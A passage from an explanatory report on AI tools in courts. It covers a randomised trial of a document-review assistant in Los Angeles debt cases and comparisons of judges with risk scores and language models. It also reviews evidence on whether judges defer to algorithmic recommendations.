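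The reviewer can click a citation to see the passage highlighted on the original page, and then makes the decision. The third step prevents the model from citing a sentence that does not exist, but it cannot prevent the model from misreading a real one or overlooking a page that matters.

Worledge and colleagues tested the assistant with 66 law students. After 80 minutes of training, each student reviewed 12 cases, spending up to ten minutes on each. The team randomly assigned half of the reviews to students who could see the assistant's recommendations and half to students who could not, with 204 reviews in each group. Students with the assistant were 6.0 per cent (5.3 percentage points) more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9 per cent (about 13 seconds) faster.

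| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment and time limit | 78% | 87% | 88% | 34% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% | 30% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% | 31% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% | 18% |
| Proof that the defendant agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% | 7% |
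| Valid sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% | 30% |
| Request consistent with the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% | 24% |

The gains in accuracy are statistically significant only for the first three requirements, which involve searching many pages for a particular fact. The assistant alone did better than the unaided students on all seven requirements, and students using the assistant did slightly better than the assistant alone on six. This last difference is too small to be sure of, but it suggests that the students did more than copy the assistant's answers.

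Much of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. Students working alone wrongly found a serious defect in 18 per cent of the cases that had none, and the assistant halved that share. It also helped them catch 17 of 18 overstated amounts, up from 11. But they caught only one more of the 11 defects serious enough to block a judgment, nine instead of eight. Students missed three of the six broken chains of ownership with or without the assistant, so some defendants would still have faced a judgment in favour of a company that had not proved it owned the debt.

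### Wrong recommendations and changed names

Based on the assistant's error rates, about 100 of the 1,428 recommendations that students saw were wrong. Worledge and colleagues report that students caught most of these mistakes. Some of the wrong recommendations they did follow concerned requirements that students without the assistant had judged correctly, so in those cases the software made the outcome worse. These losses were smaller than the gains from the assistant's correct advice.

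The researchers had expected some over-reliance and designed the citations to reduce it. They cite earlier experiments in which fluent explanations made people more likely to accept a wrong answer, while evidence people could check made them less likely to. Their study did not test the assistant without citations, so it cannot show how much the citations helped. It also lasted only one evening, and reviewers may stop opening the citations after seeing the software be right for months.

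To test for bias, the team replaced the defendant's name throughout 155 case files with names commonly associated with Asian, Black, Hispanic or white men and women. The assistant's average accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between any of the groups compared. This is reassuring about names, and it probably helps that the questions were factual. However, the files also contain addresses and lists of purchases, which can hint at a person's background and which the team left unchanged. The test also covered only the software's recommendations, not what reviewers did with them.

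### How far the Los Angeles results would carry over

An assistant may help law students new to the task more than court staff who have handled hundreds of these cases. But staff have only about four minutes per case, so an assistant that finds the right page might help them more than it helped the students, who had ten minutes. The team plans a year-long study at the court, which should resolve some of this uncertainty.

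The experiment also suggests a simpler remedy, which is to give reviewers a checklist and more time. In a random sample of 92 requests, the court had refused none, although six had defects serious enough to block a judgment. Students with no AI, but with a checklist and up to ten minutes, caught eight of the 11 serious defects in their cases. Spending six more minutes on each of 30,000 requests a year would take 3,000 hours, roughly the work of one and a half full-time employees. Worledge and colleagues reply that more staff would help, but that the number of collection cases keeps rising and debt buyers may use AI to file even more. A court could reasonably add staff and use the assistant, since students with the assistant did better than students with only the checklist.

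The stronger argument for the assistant is that it would spare some people judgments for money they do not owe. These people are defendants who never appear in court, and chatbots have so far done little to help them. Saving staff time is a weaker argument. If court staff became 25.9 per cent faster, they would save about a minute per request, or around 500 hours a year.

JudgeGPT's GPT-4 models and the Default Assistant's GPT-4.1 are several generations behind today's models. A current model would probably misread fewer documents and answer legal questions better, so the accuracy figures probably understate what a new version could do. But Pakistan's judges needed training before they used even a simple chatbot regularly, and a better model would not change the hours they spend hearing witnesses.

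### Pilots in England and India

England and India have also begun testing AI assistants in their courts. In June 2026 the UK's Ministry of Justice announced that judges in the Crown Court, which tries serious criminal cases in England and Wales, would test assistants that summarise documents, research precedents and identify cases ready for trial. Scottish Legal News' *England* (2026) reports that ministers expect to save thousands of hours of preparation. The ministry promised "highly controlled" tests before any wider use and said AI would play no part in judges' decisions. Andrew Thomas of the Criminal Bar Association, which represents criminal barristers, accepted AI as an aid but not as a substitute for judges and experienced lawyers.

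India's government told parliament in July 2026 that it was piloting two tools. One helps judges with legal research, and the other, Digital Courts 2.1, manages cases, transcribes judges' dictation and translates it. The government has set aside 535.7 million rupees for AI and other new technology in its current courts programme, according to *AI Legal Research Assistant Piloted to Aid Judges in India* (2026).

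Neither announcement included results. The English forecast of thousands of hours saved is still only a hope, and the Pakistani trial shows how hard it may be to confirm. A better study would record how long each judge or clerk spends on each case and introduce the tool at randomly chosen courts. Researchers could then compare courts with and without the tool instead of estimating its effect from the share of trained judges in each court.

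### What courts do with the time

A court can use the time it saves to decide more cases, take more care over each one or employ fewer people. Mehmood and colleagues assume the first. They value the extra cases at what it would cost to pay judges to decide them, and estimate a net saving of about $38.50 for every dollar spent on JudgeGPT, or $11.80 if the software costs three times as much per user. Both figures depend on the doubtful estimate of 1,848 cases. They also count the pay of judges whom Pakistan might never have hired, so they measure the value of extra work, not money the treasury can spend elsewhere.

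Even if the estimate were right, the effect on the backlog would be modest. An extra 1,848 cases in each of the 118 districts would come to about 218,000 a year, while the trial courts had 1.86 million cases pending. The number of cases closed nationally rose by 1.65 million between 2023 and 2024, so whatever caused that rise matters far more to the backlog than JudgeGPT does. Faster courts may also attract more cases from people who had been put off by the wait.

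In Los Angeles, several judges are considering stricter rules on what counts as evidence of a debt, even though this would mean more work for reviewers. An assistant could make the extra work manageable. It would then be harder for a company with poor records to win against someone who never responded. This improvement would not show up in the number of cases resolved, because the court would decide no more cases than before.

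Governments may also use time savings as a reason to spend less, and Scottish Legal News mentions fears that ministers will use AI instead of investing in the courts. Mehmood and colleagues warn in their ethics appendix against using performance figures to punish judges. If a ministry expects every judge with an assistant to resolve 6 per cent more cases, judges will have less time to check what the assistant wrote.

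### Searching, drafting and checking, not forecasting

None of these gains came from predicting how a court would rule. JudgeGPT's users mostly looked up law and worked on text, and the Default Assistant compares documents with a list of requirements. It recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied", which a reviewer can confirm by opening a page. This fits the advice of Kapoor and colleagues to concentrate on narrow tasks for which the software has all the information it needs.

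Earlier experiments cited by Worledge and colleagues suggest that the form of the help also matters. In one, 206 law students reviewed legal complaints with different kinds of AI assistance. Highlighting the important passages cut their time by 30 per cent without a measurable loss of quality, while AI summaries made them neither faster nor better. Highlights take readers to the original words, but careful readers of a summary may still have to go through the document to check that nothing is missing. In another experiment, 59 law students with access to GPT-4 completed drafting assignments much faster, with little change in the quality of their work.

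The prompts closest to prediction are those in which Pakistani judges asked how a case should end. The trial cannot show whether these prompts made anyone faster or more accurate, because it measured case output only for whole districts and had no independent record of the right result in each case. A judge can save time with a forecast only by accepting it without working through the case, and then the software has decided the case.

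## Do machines decide more consistently or correctly than judges?

Supporters of automated legal judgment systems answer criticism of the systems' errors by pointing out that judges make errors too. They argue that a system should be compared with the judge who would otherwise decide the case, in a hurry and with a long list of hearings. A risk score that ranks the wrong defendant as more dangerous 30 per cent of the time would still be an improvement on a judge who does so 40 per cent of the time. The economist Mullainathan makes this argument in a co-written paper, which describes US criminal justice as inconsistent in its judgments, mistaken in its predictions and unequal in its effects.

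The argument is sound, but it doesn't show that any particular program does better than a judge. That requires comparing the two on the same cases, which is harder than it sounds.

### How consistent are judges?

Judges' decisions can depend on things that have nothing to do with the case. In *anchoring*, for example, a number someone has just seen pulls their later estimate toward it. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) cites an experiment in which the number rolled on loaded dice made the sentences proposed for the same crime longer or shorter. It also cites a study of Israeli parole boards, which granted about 65 per cent of requests just after a food break and almost none just before the next one. Critics note that the boards did not hear cases in random order, so hunger may not be the cause.

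Asylum cases provide stronger evidence because some courts assign them to judges at random, so each judge should receive a similar mix of applicants. Yet Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report extreme differences between judges' decisions in these cases. Some judges also seem less likely to grant asylum if they granted it to the previous applicant, as if they thought a run of grants had to end.

Judges often say they weigh many factors when they actually rely on one or two. US federal courts apply tests with up to thirteen factors to decide whether two trademarks are confusingly similar, but two of the factors appear to determine the result. In an experiment on bail, a rule using only two factors best described how 75.5 per cent of the participants decided.

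Some of the differences fall along racial lines. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, attribute two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants in New York City to the release decisions rather than to differences in risk.

However, two judges can disagree without either making a mistake, because they may see the same risk in a defendant but differ on how much risk justifies jail. A judge who uses only two factors may also decide well if they are the right two. These studies are therefore better evidence that judges are inconsistent than that they are often wrong.

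### Why a fair comparison is difficult

Suppose a program would have released 50 defendants whom a judge sent to jail. Nobody knows how many of them would have missed court, because that outcome can be observed only for defendants whom judges release. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem. They can't solve it by assuming that the jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same age and record, because the judge may have jailed them for something the record leaves out, such as a threat made in the courtroom.

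The other difficulty is that judges have aims besides prediction. A judge may release a woman who will probably miss a hearing because she would lose her job if she were jailed. A study that counts only missed hearings would score that decision as an error, even though the judge predicted correctly and was also considering her job. Economists call such unmeasured aims *omitted payoffs*. They are a bigger problem in sentencing than in bail, because judges also consider punishment and deterrence when sentencing.

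### Bail decisions in New York

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, dealt with both problems better than most. They studied bail in New York City partly because state law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court, which left less room for other aims. To handle the missing outcomes, they relied on the city's courts assigning cases more or less at random to judges who differ in leniency.

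The following invented numbers show the reasoning. A lenient judge and a strict judge each receive 1,000 similar defendants.

| | Released | Missed court |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 900 | 135 |
| Strict judge | 800 | 115 |
| Lenient judge's releases, after the program jails 100 of them | 800 | 90 |

Kleinberg's group knows what happened to all 900 people whom the lenient judge released. They let the program pick the 100 riskiest to jail, using only what was on record at the time. That leaves 800 people released, as many as the strict judge released. If fewer of the program's 800 missed court than of the strict judge's 800, the program chose better. The method cannot cover the 100 people whom even the lenient judge jailed, so the group tried a range of assumptions about how those people would have behaved if released.

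In the simulations, the program could reduce crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9 per cent fewer people without increasing crime. "Crime" here mostly means failing to appear in court. The program could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities. The gains remained when the researchers allowed for judges' possible concern for defendants who had jobs or families.

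The study also suggests that judges gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people accused of something minor and jail low-risk people accused of something serious. Stricter judges jailed extra defendants from across the whole range of risk, rather than the riskiest of the people whom lenient judges released. A model trained to imitate the judges, with no information about who later missed court, made better decisions than they did. This model lacked both the judges' private information and the noise in their decisions, so its success suggests that the harm from the noise outweighed the benefit of the information.

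These figures show what might happen if every judge followed the program, which no court has tried. When a trial in Wisconsin gave judges risk scores as advice, their errors did not change significantly. Kleinberg's program was also more sophisticated than the points-based tools that courts use. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a comparison in which the Public Safety Assessment's recommendations, on their own, were wrong more often than judges' decisions and called for cash bail unnecessarily.

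### Which judges make mistakes?

Kleinberg's result depends on the assumption that judges' goals roughly matched those set by law. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) reanalyzes the New York data with a test that gives judges much more benefit of the doubt. The test finds a mistake only when no combination of preferences and private information could make a judge's decisions sensible.

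For example, suppose a judge releases one group of defendants, 40 per cent of whom miss court, but jails another group, of whom only 20 per cent would have missed court even on the most pessimistic estimate. No consistent attitude to risk can explain both decisions, because a judge who tolerates a 40 per cent risk would also tolerate a 20 per cent one.

Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, applied the test to the 25 busiest judges, who decided 243,118 cases between 2008 and 2013. At least five of them made systematic mistakes about who would miss court, and the test found as many as eight, depending on which features of a defendant the judges were allowed to care about. These judges treated very safe and very risky people too much alike. The clearest mistakes all involved defendants in the lowest or highest fifth of predicted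 risk, and the test found no mistakes in the middle of the range.

The 20 per cent figure is a minimum, because the test cannot detect a bad decision if the judge could conceivably have had private information that justified it. But the figure could be too high if one of the test's assumptions is wrong, namely that only features such as age, race or a felony charge affect how much a judge minds jailing someone. A judge who is more reluctant to jail married people, for example, could appear to be making mistakes.

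The results for replacing judges are mixed. Letting the program decide the types of case in which judges made mistakes worked at least as well as leaving those cases to judges, under a range of assumptions about the harm of needless detention. Letting it decide every case brought no gain or a loss over a wide range of those assumptions, even when it replaced judges who had made mistakes. The evidence therefore better supports a program that advises only on the safest and riskiest defendants than one that decides every case. New York changed its bail law in 2019, so today's judges may make different mistakes.

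### Can amateurs do as well as COMPAS?

*The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) compared people's predictions with those of COMPAS for the same defendants. COMPAS is a commercial risk assessment tool best known for a dispute over its error rates for Black and white defendants. Dressel and Farid paid 400 people online to read 50 short descriptions each and predict whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. The descriptions gave the defendant's sex, age, current charge and number of earlier adult and juvenile offences. Participants were right 62 per cent of the time on average, compared with 65 per cent for COMPAS. A simple formula with two inputs did almost as well as COMPAS, which had 137.

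Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, suspected that the earlier study's design had helped the amateurs. It gave them only the most useful facts and told them after each answer whether they were right. Judges usually have to pick out the useful facts from reports and statements, and often never learn what happened to a defendant. Lin's group recruited 645 people for four experiments, one of which followed the earlier design and got nearly the same result as the earlier study. Participants were right 64 per cent of the time and COMPAS 65 per cent.

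The software did better in three other sets of cases, especially when participants had no feedback. In one set, only 11 per cent of defendants were rearrested for a violent crime. COMPAS was right 89 per cent of the time, while participants without feedback were right 60 per cent of the time because they greatly overestimated the danger, even though the researchers had told them the base rate. Predicting that nobody would be rearrested would also have been right 89 per cent of the time, so the gap mainly reflects the participants' errors rather than COMPAS's skill.

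A test of how well participants ranked people by risk is more informative. For another set of people, 9 per cent of whom returned to prison, the researchers gave participants ten extra facts about each person, such as employment and drug use. The half that participants rated riskiest included 58 per cent of those who returned to prison, barely better than the 50 per cent expected by chance. The half that the Level of Service Inventory rated riskiest included 74 per cent. The researchers' own statistical model reached 80 per cent and made good use of the extra facts, which participants generally did not.

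Scientific American reported that researchers from the earlier study contested these results. Both experiments tested online volunteers rather than judges. Judges have experience that the volunteers lack, but they also hear much more irrelevant information. On balance, simple formulas seem to rank people by risk at least as well as unaided humans, and often better.

### A war-crimes appeal

Unlike bail decisions, most legal decisions have no outcome that researchers can check. *Judge AI*, by Eric Posner and Shivam Saran, tested a language model on an appeal that the researchers Spamann and Klöhn had earlier given to 31 US federal judges.

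The appeal was based on a real case at the war-crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A lower court had convicted a military chief of aiding war crimes by supporting another army that committed them. The legal question was whether such help must be "specifically directed" at the crimes. Some judges received a precedent under which it must, which favoured overturning the conviction, and others received one under which it need not. The researchers also varied the description of the defendant. In one version he deeply regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, while in the other he showed no remorse and mocked the tribunal.

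The judges upheld the unsympathetic defendant's conviction significantly more often than the sympathetic one's, and the precedent made no significant difference to them. OpenAI's GPT-4o decided each of the four versions 25 times. The precedent significantly affected its decisions, but the defendant's sympathetic or unsympathetic portrayal did not. GPT-4o and the judges differed most when the precedent supported the conviction and the defendant was sympathetic. In that version, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, compared with about 40 per cent of the judges. Its decisions resembled those of 91 law students who had taken part in a later experiment.

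GPT-4o followed precedent only partly, however. When the precedent favoured overturning the conviction, the model upheld it 22 percentage points less often, but still did so about three-quarters of the time. Posner and Saran suspect that the model is biased towards upholding rulings because most appeals fail. They also had to give GPT-4o summaries of the longest documents, which may have removed some details that made the defendant sympathetic.

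Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges. They told it that sympathy influences real judges and that it should take this into account, but it still dismissed the defendant's good works as irrelevant to his guilt. When they told it to decide as a legal realist, someone who looks beyond formal rules to consequences and morality, it used moral arguments to reach the same result. The defendant's character affected its answers only when they asked it to assess the ruling as a legal scholar.

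Of 14 later reruns of the experiment, mostly on newer models, 12 gave results closer to the students' than to the judges'. But of eight reruns with the full documents, three showed a sympathy effect like the judges' and one showed the reverse. Language models therefore do not always ignore sympathy.

### A car accident and a limit on damages

Because few judges see a war-crimes appeal, Posner and Saran's *Silicon Formalism* (2026) used a more ordinary case, which Klerman and Spamann had tested on 61 federal judges. A woman was badly injured in a crash while her friend was driving, and a court valued her pain, disfigurement and similar losses at $750,000. Kansas law limited such damages to $250,000, while Nebraska law had no limit. The judge had to decide which state's law applied.

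The answer depended on where the lawsuit took place. Wyoming's strict rule applies the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota's looser standard applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the experimenters took to mean the state where both people had lived. They also varied where the crash happened and which of the two friends seemed more sympathetic, making eight versions.

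| Who decided | Decisions that followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| 61 federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

GPT-5 made the legally expected choice in all 200 runs. The judges did so about half the time, but their choices were not random. Only 31 per cent of them applied Kansas law, with its limit on compensation, although it was the correct choice for 46 per cent of them. Posner and Saran think many judges were unwilling to deny a badly injured woman most of her compensation. Neither the judges nor any of the models favoured the more sympathetic person.

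GPT-4.1 was consistent but not always correct. It always chose the law of the state where both people had lived, whichever court was supposed to be deciding the case, so its answers were all right under South Dakota's standard and all wrong under Wyoming's rule. A judge's occasional lapse affects a few people, but a mistake like this in software used by a whole court system would affect every similar case.

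The judges worked under artificial conditions, with 50 minutes for this case, about an hour for the war-crimes appeal, and no clerks or colleagues to consult. Both experiments also used facts that a court had already settled, so neither tested the ability to decide which witness is telling the truth.

### Is following the rules a virtue?

Legal scholars disagree about what these results mean for good judging. Formalists believe that judges should apply rules and precedents whatever they think of the result, so they find GPT-5's record impressive and the judges' worrying. Sympathy seems to have influenced the judges in the war-crimes experiment, but none of them mentioned it in their written reasons, and a losing party cannot challenge a reason that the judge never gave. Similarly, under New York bail law, judges should consider only the risk of flight, so if they also consider the seriousness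 of the charge, they undermine a choice that the legislature made.

Legal realists reply that no legislature can foresee every case, and that judges' freedom to depart from a rule prevents absurd or cruel results. The limit on damages supports their argument. Fourteen US state supreme courts have struck down such limits, and Kansas's did so in 2019, a year or two after the 61 judges took part. The judges who avoided the limit held a view that later became law. But they could have criticised the limit openly, and few of their written opinions mentioned its effect on the injured woman.

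Posner and Saran also question whether all of the judges' departures from the expected law were errors. South Dakota's standard lists several considerations, including where the injury and the conduct that caused it occurred. One judge reasonably argued for Kansas law because the crash, the car rental and the medical treatment were all in Kansas. Wyoming's rule leaves no room for such arguments. Giving each version equal weight, the judges followed the expected law in about 45 per cent of cases under South Dakota's standard and 77 per cent under Wyoming's rule. Much of the gap between the judges and GPT-5 may therefore reflect legitimate judgment, although the judges were still wrong in nearly a quarter of cases under Wyoming's rule.

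*Judge AI* also argues that following precedent doesn't make GPT-4o a better judge than the professionals, because law students would then be better judges too, which few people would accept. That doesn't seem to follow, since students might be better at ignoring a defendant's character and worse at almost everything else a judge does. The judges in the experiment also upheld the sympathetic defendant's conviction more often when the precedent favoured overturning it than when the precedent supported it. That is hard to defend as good judgment, though with only 31 judges it may be chance.

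### What does "correct" mean here?

A bail prediction can be checked against whether the defendant comes to court, but no later event shows whether the war-crimes appeal was decided correctly. If the correct decision is defined as the one most judges would make, a program can match judges but never be better than them. The highest court's rulings are another possible standard, but they change. The two precedents in the experiment were real decisions of the same tribunal. The 2004 decision required that help be specifically directed at the crimes and the 2014 decision did not, so a judge who required this would have been following the law in 2005 but not in 2015.

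Researchers can identify bad decisions without knowing the right one. They can change a detail that should not matter and see whether the result changes, or check whether the reasons given support the decision. In the war-crimes experiment, three of the 31 judges wrote reasons that pointed to the opposite of their decision, while none of GPT-4o's 100 opinions did so.

Software can be very inconsistent. Posner and Saran cite a study that tested models from 2024 on invented disputes. When asked the same question again about which side should win, some changed their answer in up to half of the disputes. In a small test, Liu asked Gemini 2.5 Flash ten times to set damages in the same discrimination case, and the awards ranged from $20 million to $325 million. GPT-5's 200 identical successes suggest that newer models are much more consistent when a rule gives a clear answer. No such rule sets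 the amount of damages, and neither of Posner and Saran's experiments tested that task.

*Judge AI* concludes that software, with review by human judges, might decide some low-stakes disputes where the rules apply mechanically and people agree that they should. Those disputes may be hard to identify in advance. Wyoming's rule about car accidents looks as mechanical as any, yet some federal judges declined to follow it.

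## Do users defer to the output, even when it is wrong?

Judges often disregard the risk scores they receive, so there is little evidence that they follow scores blindly. There is less research on text written by language models, but such text is more concerning because invented material has already appeared in signed court orders.

Critics mainly fear automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. Following a wrong output is called over-reliance, and rejecting a correct one is called under-reliance. Both mistakes weaken the case for using an assistant.

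### Why people might defer

A judge can accept a precedent from the system in a second or spend twenty minutes reading the case, and the reading comes to seem pointless if the last fifty answers were right. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a study of recruiters, Dell'Acqua found that those who worked with lower-quality AI learned to interact better with it and improved their performance. This effect came from the more experienced recruiters. Hiring differs from judging, but the result suggests that a very good tool can make its users less attentive.

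People may also trust a calculation more than a person's opinion. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore report six experiments in which lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. A defendant's score of 4 out of 6 looks like a measurement, but the tools that produce such scores often rank defendants wrongly.

Anchoring can work without trust, since the dice that changed proposed sentences had no authority. A judge who sees "14 months" on the screen before thinking about the sentence may start from 14 and adjust too little, even while doubting the software.

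Fear of blame gives judges a reason to follow a recommendation they do not believe. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019), judges said that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for the judge than jailing someone who would not have reoffended. A low risk score offers some protection from blame. The economist Albright found evidence of this where bail judges received recommendations in only some cases. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases, which is consistent with judges feeling less at risk of blame if a release went wrong.

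Institutions can also add pressure to defer, for example by requiring a supervisor's approval or a written reason whenever someone overrides the system's recommendation. Disagreeing then takes more work than clicking to agree, and may mean an awkward conversation.

### Why agreement rates do not measure harm

Researchers often report how frequently people agree with a tool. That number reveals very little about whether the tool helps or harms them.

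Suppose a judge working alone decides 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases correctly, a tool decides 85 correctly, and their errors are independent. Both are right in 68 cases (0.80 × 0.85), only the tool is right in 17, only the judge is right in 12, and both are wrong in 3. The judge's accuracy with the tool then depends on when the judge follows it.

| How the judge uses the tool | Final decisions that match the tool | Correct decisions |
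|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 71 | 80 |
| Always follows it | 100 | 85 |
| Follows it in a random half of cases | 85.5 | 82.5 |
| Follows it only when it is right | 88 | 97 |
| Follows it only when it is wrong | 83 | 68 |

In the last three rows, the judge agrees with the tool 83 to 88 per cent of the time, but the number of correct decisions ranges from 68 to 97. A judge who always defers to the tool decides five more cases correctly than a judge working alone, but gets wrong the 12 cases that only the judge would have got right.

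No real judge could reach 97 correct decisions, because that would require knowing when the tool is wrong. The example also overstates the benefit of combining judge and tool, because it assumes their errors are independent. Judges and tools often rely on the same criminal record and may make the same mistakes. If the judge were also wrong in all 15 cases the tool gets wrong, even perfect use of the tool would give only 85 correct decisions.

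### Two randomised trials of a risk score

The best field evidence comes from Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges choose soon after an arrest between cash bail and a signature bond, which requires no deposit. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) describes an experiment there. For 30 months between 2017 and 2019, an independent member of the court's staff calculated the Public Safety Assessment for each case but put it in the judge's file only if the case number was even. Researchers then tracked each defendant for two years.

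Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests.

| Judge's decision and tool's recommendation | Score hidden | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Both signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Both cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Judge signature bond, tool cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge cash bail, tool signature bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |
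| **Total agreement** | **69.9%** | **75.5%** |

Judges agreed with the tool in about 70 per cent of cases when they could not see its recommendation, so none of that agreement was deference. Showing them the score raised agreement by between five and six percentage points. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi say judges followed the score 70 per cent of the time, but that is the figure for judges who had not seen it. About a quarter of defendants received cash bail whether or not the judge saw the score.

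The selective labels problem kept the researchers from counting every mistake, but they could still compare cases decided with and without the score. Suppose that N of every 1,000 defendants would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. N is unknown, but random assignment makes it about the same in both groups. If judges without the score give signature bonds to 560 of these people, they set needless bail for N − 560. If judges with the score give signature bonds to 580, they set needless bail for N − 580, which is 20 fewer people whatever N is.

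Using this method, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in errors when judges saw the score, whether the outcome was a missed hearing, a new crime or a new violent crime. The estimates were fairly precise, so a large benefit or harm is unlikely. Judges also showed little skill in choosing when to depart from the recommendation.

The tool recommended cash bail for more than a third of defendants, and its recommendations were wrong more often than the judges' decisions. A language model that the researchers tested as a replacement also did worse than the judges, though it was a model available in 2024. In Dane County, more deference to the tool would therefore have meant more people having to pay bail unnecessarily.

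*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a larger trial, covering 9,855 first arrests in four Utah counties, in which judges were harsher than the tool. The judges decided from a paper file, without a hearing, so they had less information of their own than judges who see the defendant, and arguably more reason to rely on the score. Even with the score, they set cash bail against a recommendation of release in 46.1 per cent of all cases, compared with 52.7 per cent without it. Total agreement, calculated from the published shares, rose from about 42 to 48 per cent.

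The score therefore moved judges by about six points in both places. It made them more lenient in Utah but did not change the overall use of cash bail in Wisconsin. It is harder to establish whether the Utah judges improved. Imai and colleagues point out that a risk score predicts what a defendant will do if released without bail, but not whether bail would prevent it. Some people would commit a new crime either way, and bail burdens them with no benefit. The researchers found that their ranking of judges alone, judges with scores, and other decision rules changed with the weight they gave to such burdens.

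### Virginia's judges used the scores less over time

In the early 2000s, Virginia's courts began using risk scores when sentencing people for nonviolent felonies and sex offences. A nonviolent offender who scored below a cut-off was recommended for diversion from prison or jail. Stevenson and Doleac compared people just below the cut-off with people just above it, who were almost identical apart from the recommendation. Those just below were six percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter.

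The scores therefore influenced judges, but fewer than half of the people recommended for diversion received it. Overall incarceration of nonviolent offenders did not change, because shorter sentences for low scorers balanced longer ones for high scorers. The researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time. If automation bias grew with habit, we would expect their use of the scores to increase.

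Much of the disagreement concerned age. Young people reoffend more, so the tool gave them higher scores, while judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency. After the courts adopted the tool, young defendants became four percentage points more likely to be incarcerated, relative to older ones. If judges had always followed the tool, that figure would have been 15 points. If a study scored these judges only on predicting crime, their leniency would count as under-reliance, but many of them probably understood the risk and thought a 19-year-old deserved another chance.

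The state designed its risk tool for sex offences to allow longer sentences for high-risk offenders and made no provision for shorter ones. Sentences for high scorers rose by 34 per cent at the cut-off, but the average sentence for sex offences fell after the courts adopted the tool. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have given judges a "political shield" for leniency. If so, judges used the tool to justify sentences they already wanted to give, which is a poor example of automation bias.

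In the version published in 2024, Stevenson and Doleac also found no detectable gains in public safety or reductions in incarceration. Their simulations suggest that strict adherence to the tool's output would have reduced incarceration but lengthened sentences for young people.

### Most judges override badly, and a few do it well

Overrides are valuable only if judges have relevant knowledge that the tool lacks. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang tested this in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, using bail decisions in a US city from October 2016 onward, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most made overrides no better than random. The other 10 per cent outperformed it on both accuracy and fairness.

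According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the researchers looked for what distinguished the good judges from the others by collecting details that the algorithm lacked, such as homelessness, an out-of-state address and aggravating circumstances, and using them to predict each judge's decisions. The extra details improved predictions for the good judges but worsened them for the others. The good judges were less likely to release people with aggravating circumstances or a charge of violence against an adult. The others tended to jail people with an out-of-state address, although an address is a weak predictor of whether someone will miss court or commit a crime.

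Only about six of the 62 judges in the study were in the successful group, so the account of their methods is suggestive at best. Still, a rule that made overriding harder for everyone would improve the decisions of most of these judges and worsen those of the few whose overrides help.

This study and the Dane County trial, where the tool alone did worse than the judges, examined different courts and measured different things, so their results don't necessarily conflict. The Dane County trial compared whole sets of decisions, while Angelova's group looked at what happened when judges departed from a recommendation. Whether deference would help depends on the local tool and the local judges, so a court cannot assume that another court's results apply to it.

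Evidence from outside the courts suggests that experienced staff can notice bad scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied workers who screen calls to a child-abuse hotline with the help of a risk score. The workers were less likely to follow the displayed score when it misestimated the risk, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Information from the call itself probably helped them.

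Lawmakers and judges often say that a human decision-maker protects against a flawed tool. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) criticises that reasoning in a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that allowed judges to use COMPAS in sentencing provided they kept their discretion. The paper argues that the court should have examined the tool's quality instead, because judges often use their discretion to be more punitive. Angelova's results support this argument, since most overrides in that study did not correct an error.

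### Catalonia, where staff almost never disagree

RisCanvi, which has rated prisoners in Catalonia as low, medium or high risk since 2009, seems to fit the critics' fears better. Prison staff and judges use its ratings in decisions on parole and temporary leave. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* reports that about 100 "validators" confirm or change the software's ratings. Jordi Camps, an official at the Catalan justice department, estimated that they choose the same rating as the software in at least 95 per cent of cases.

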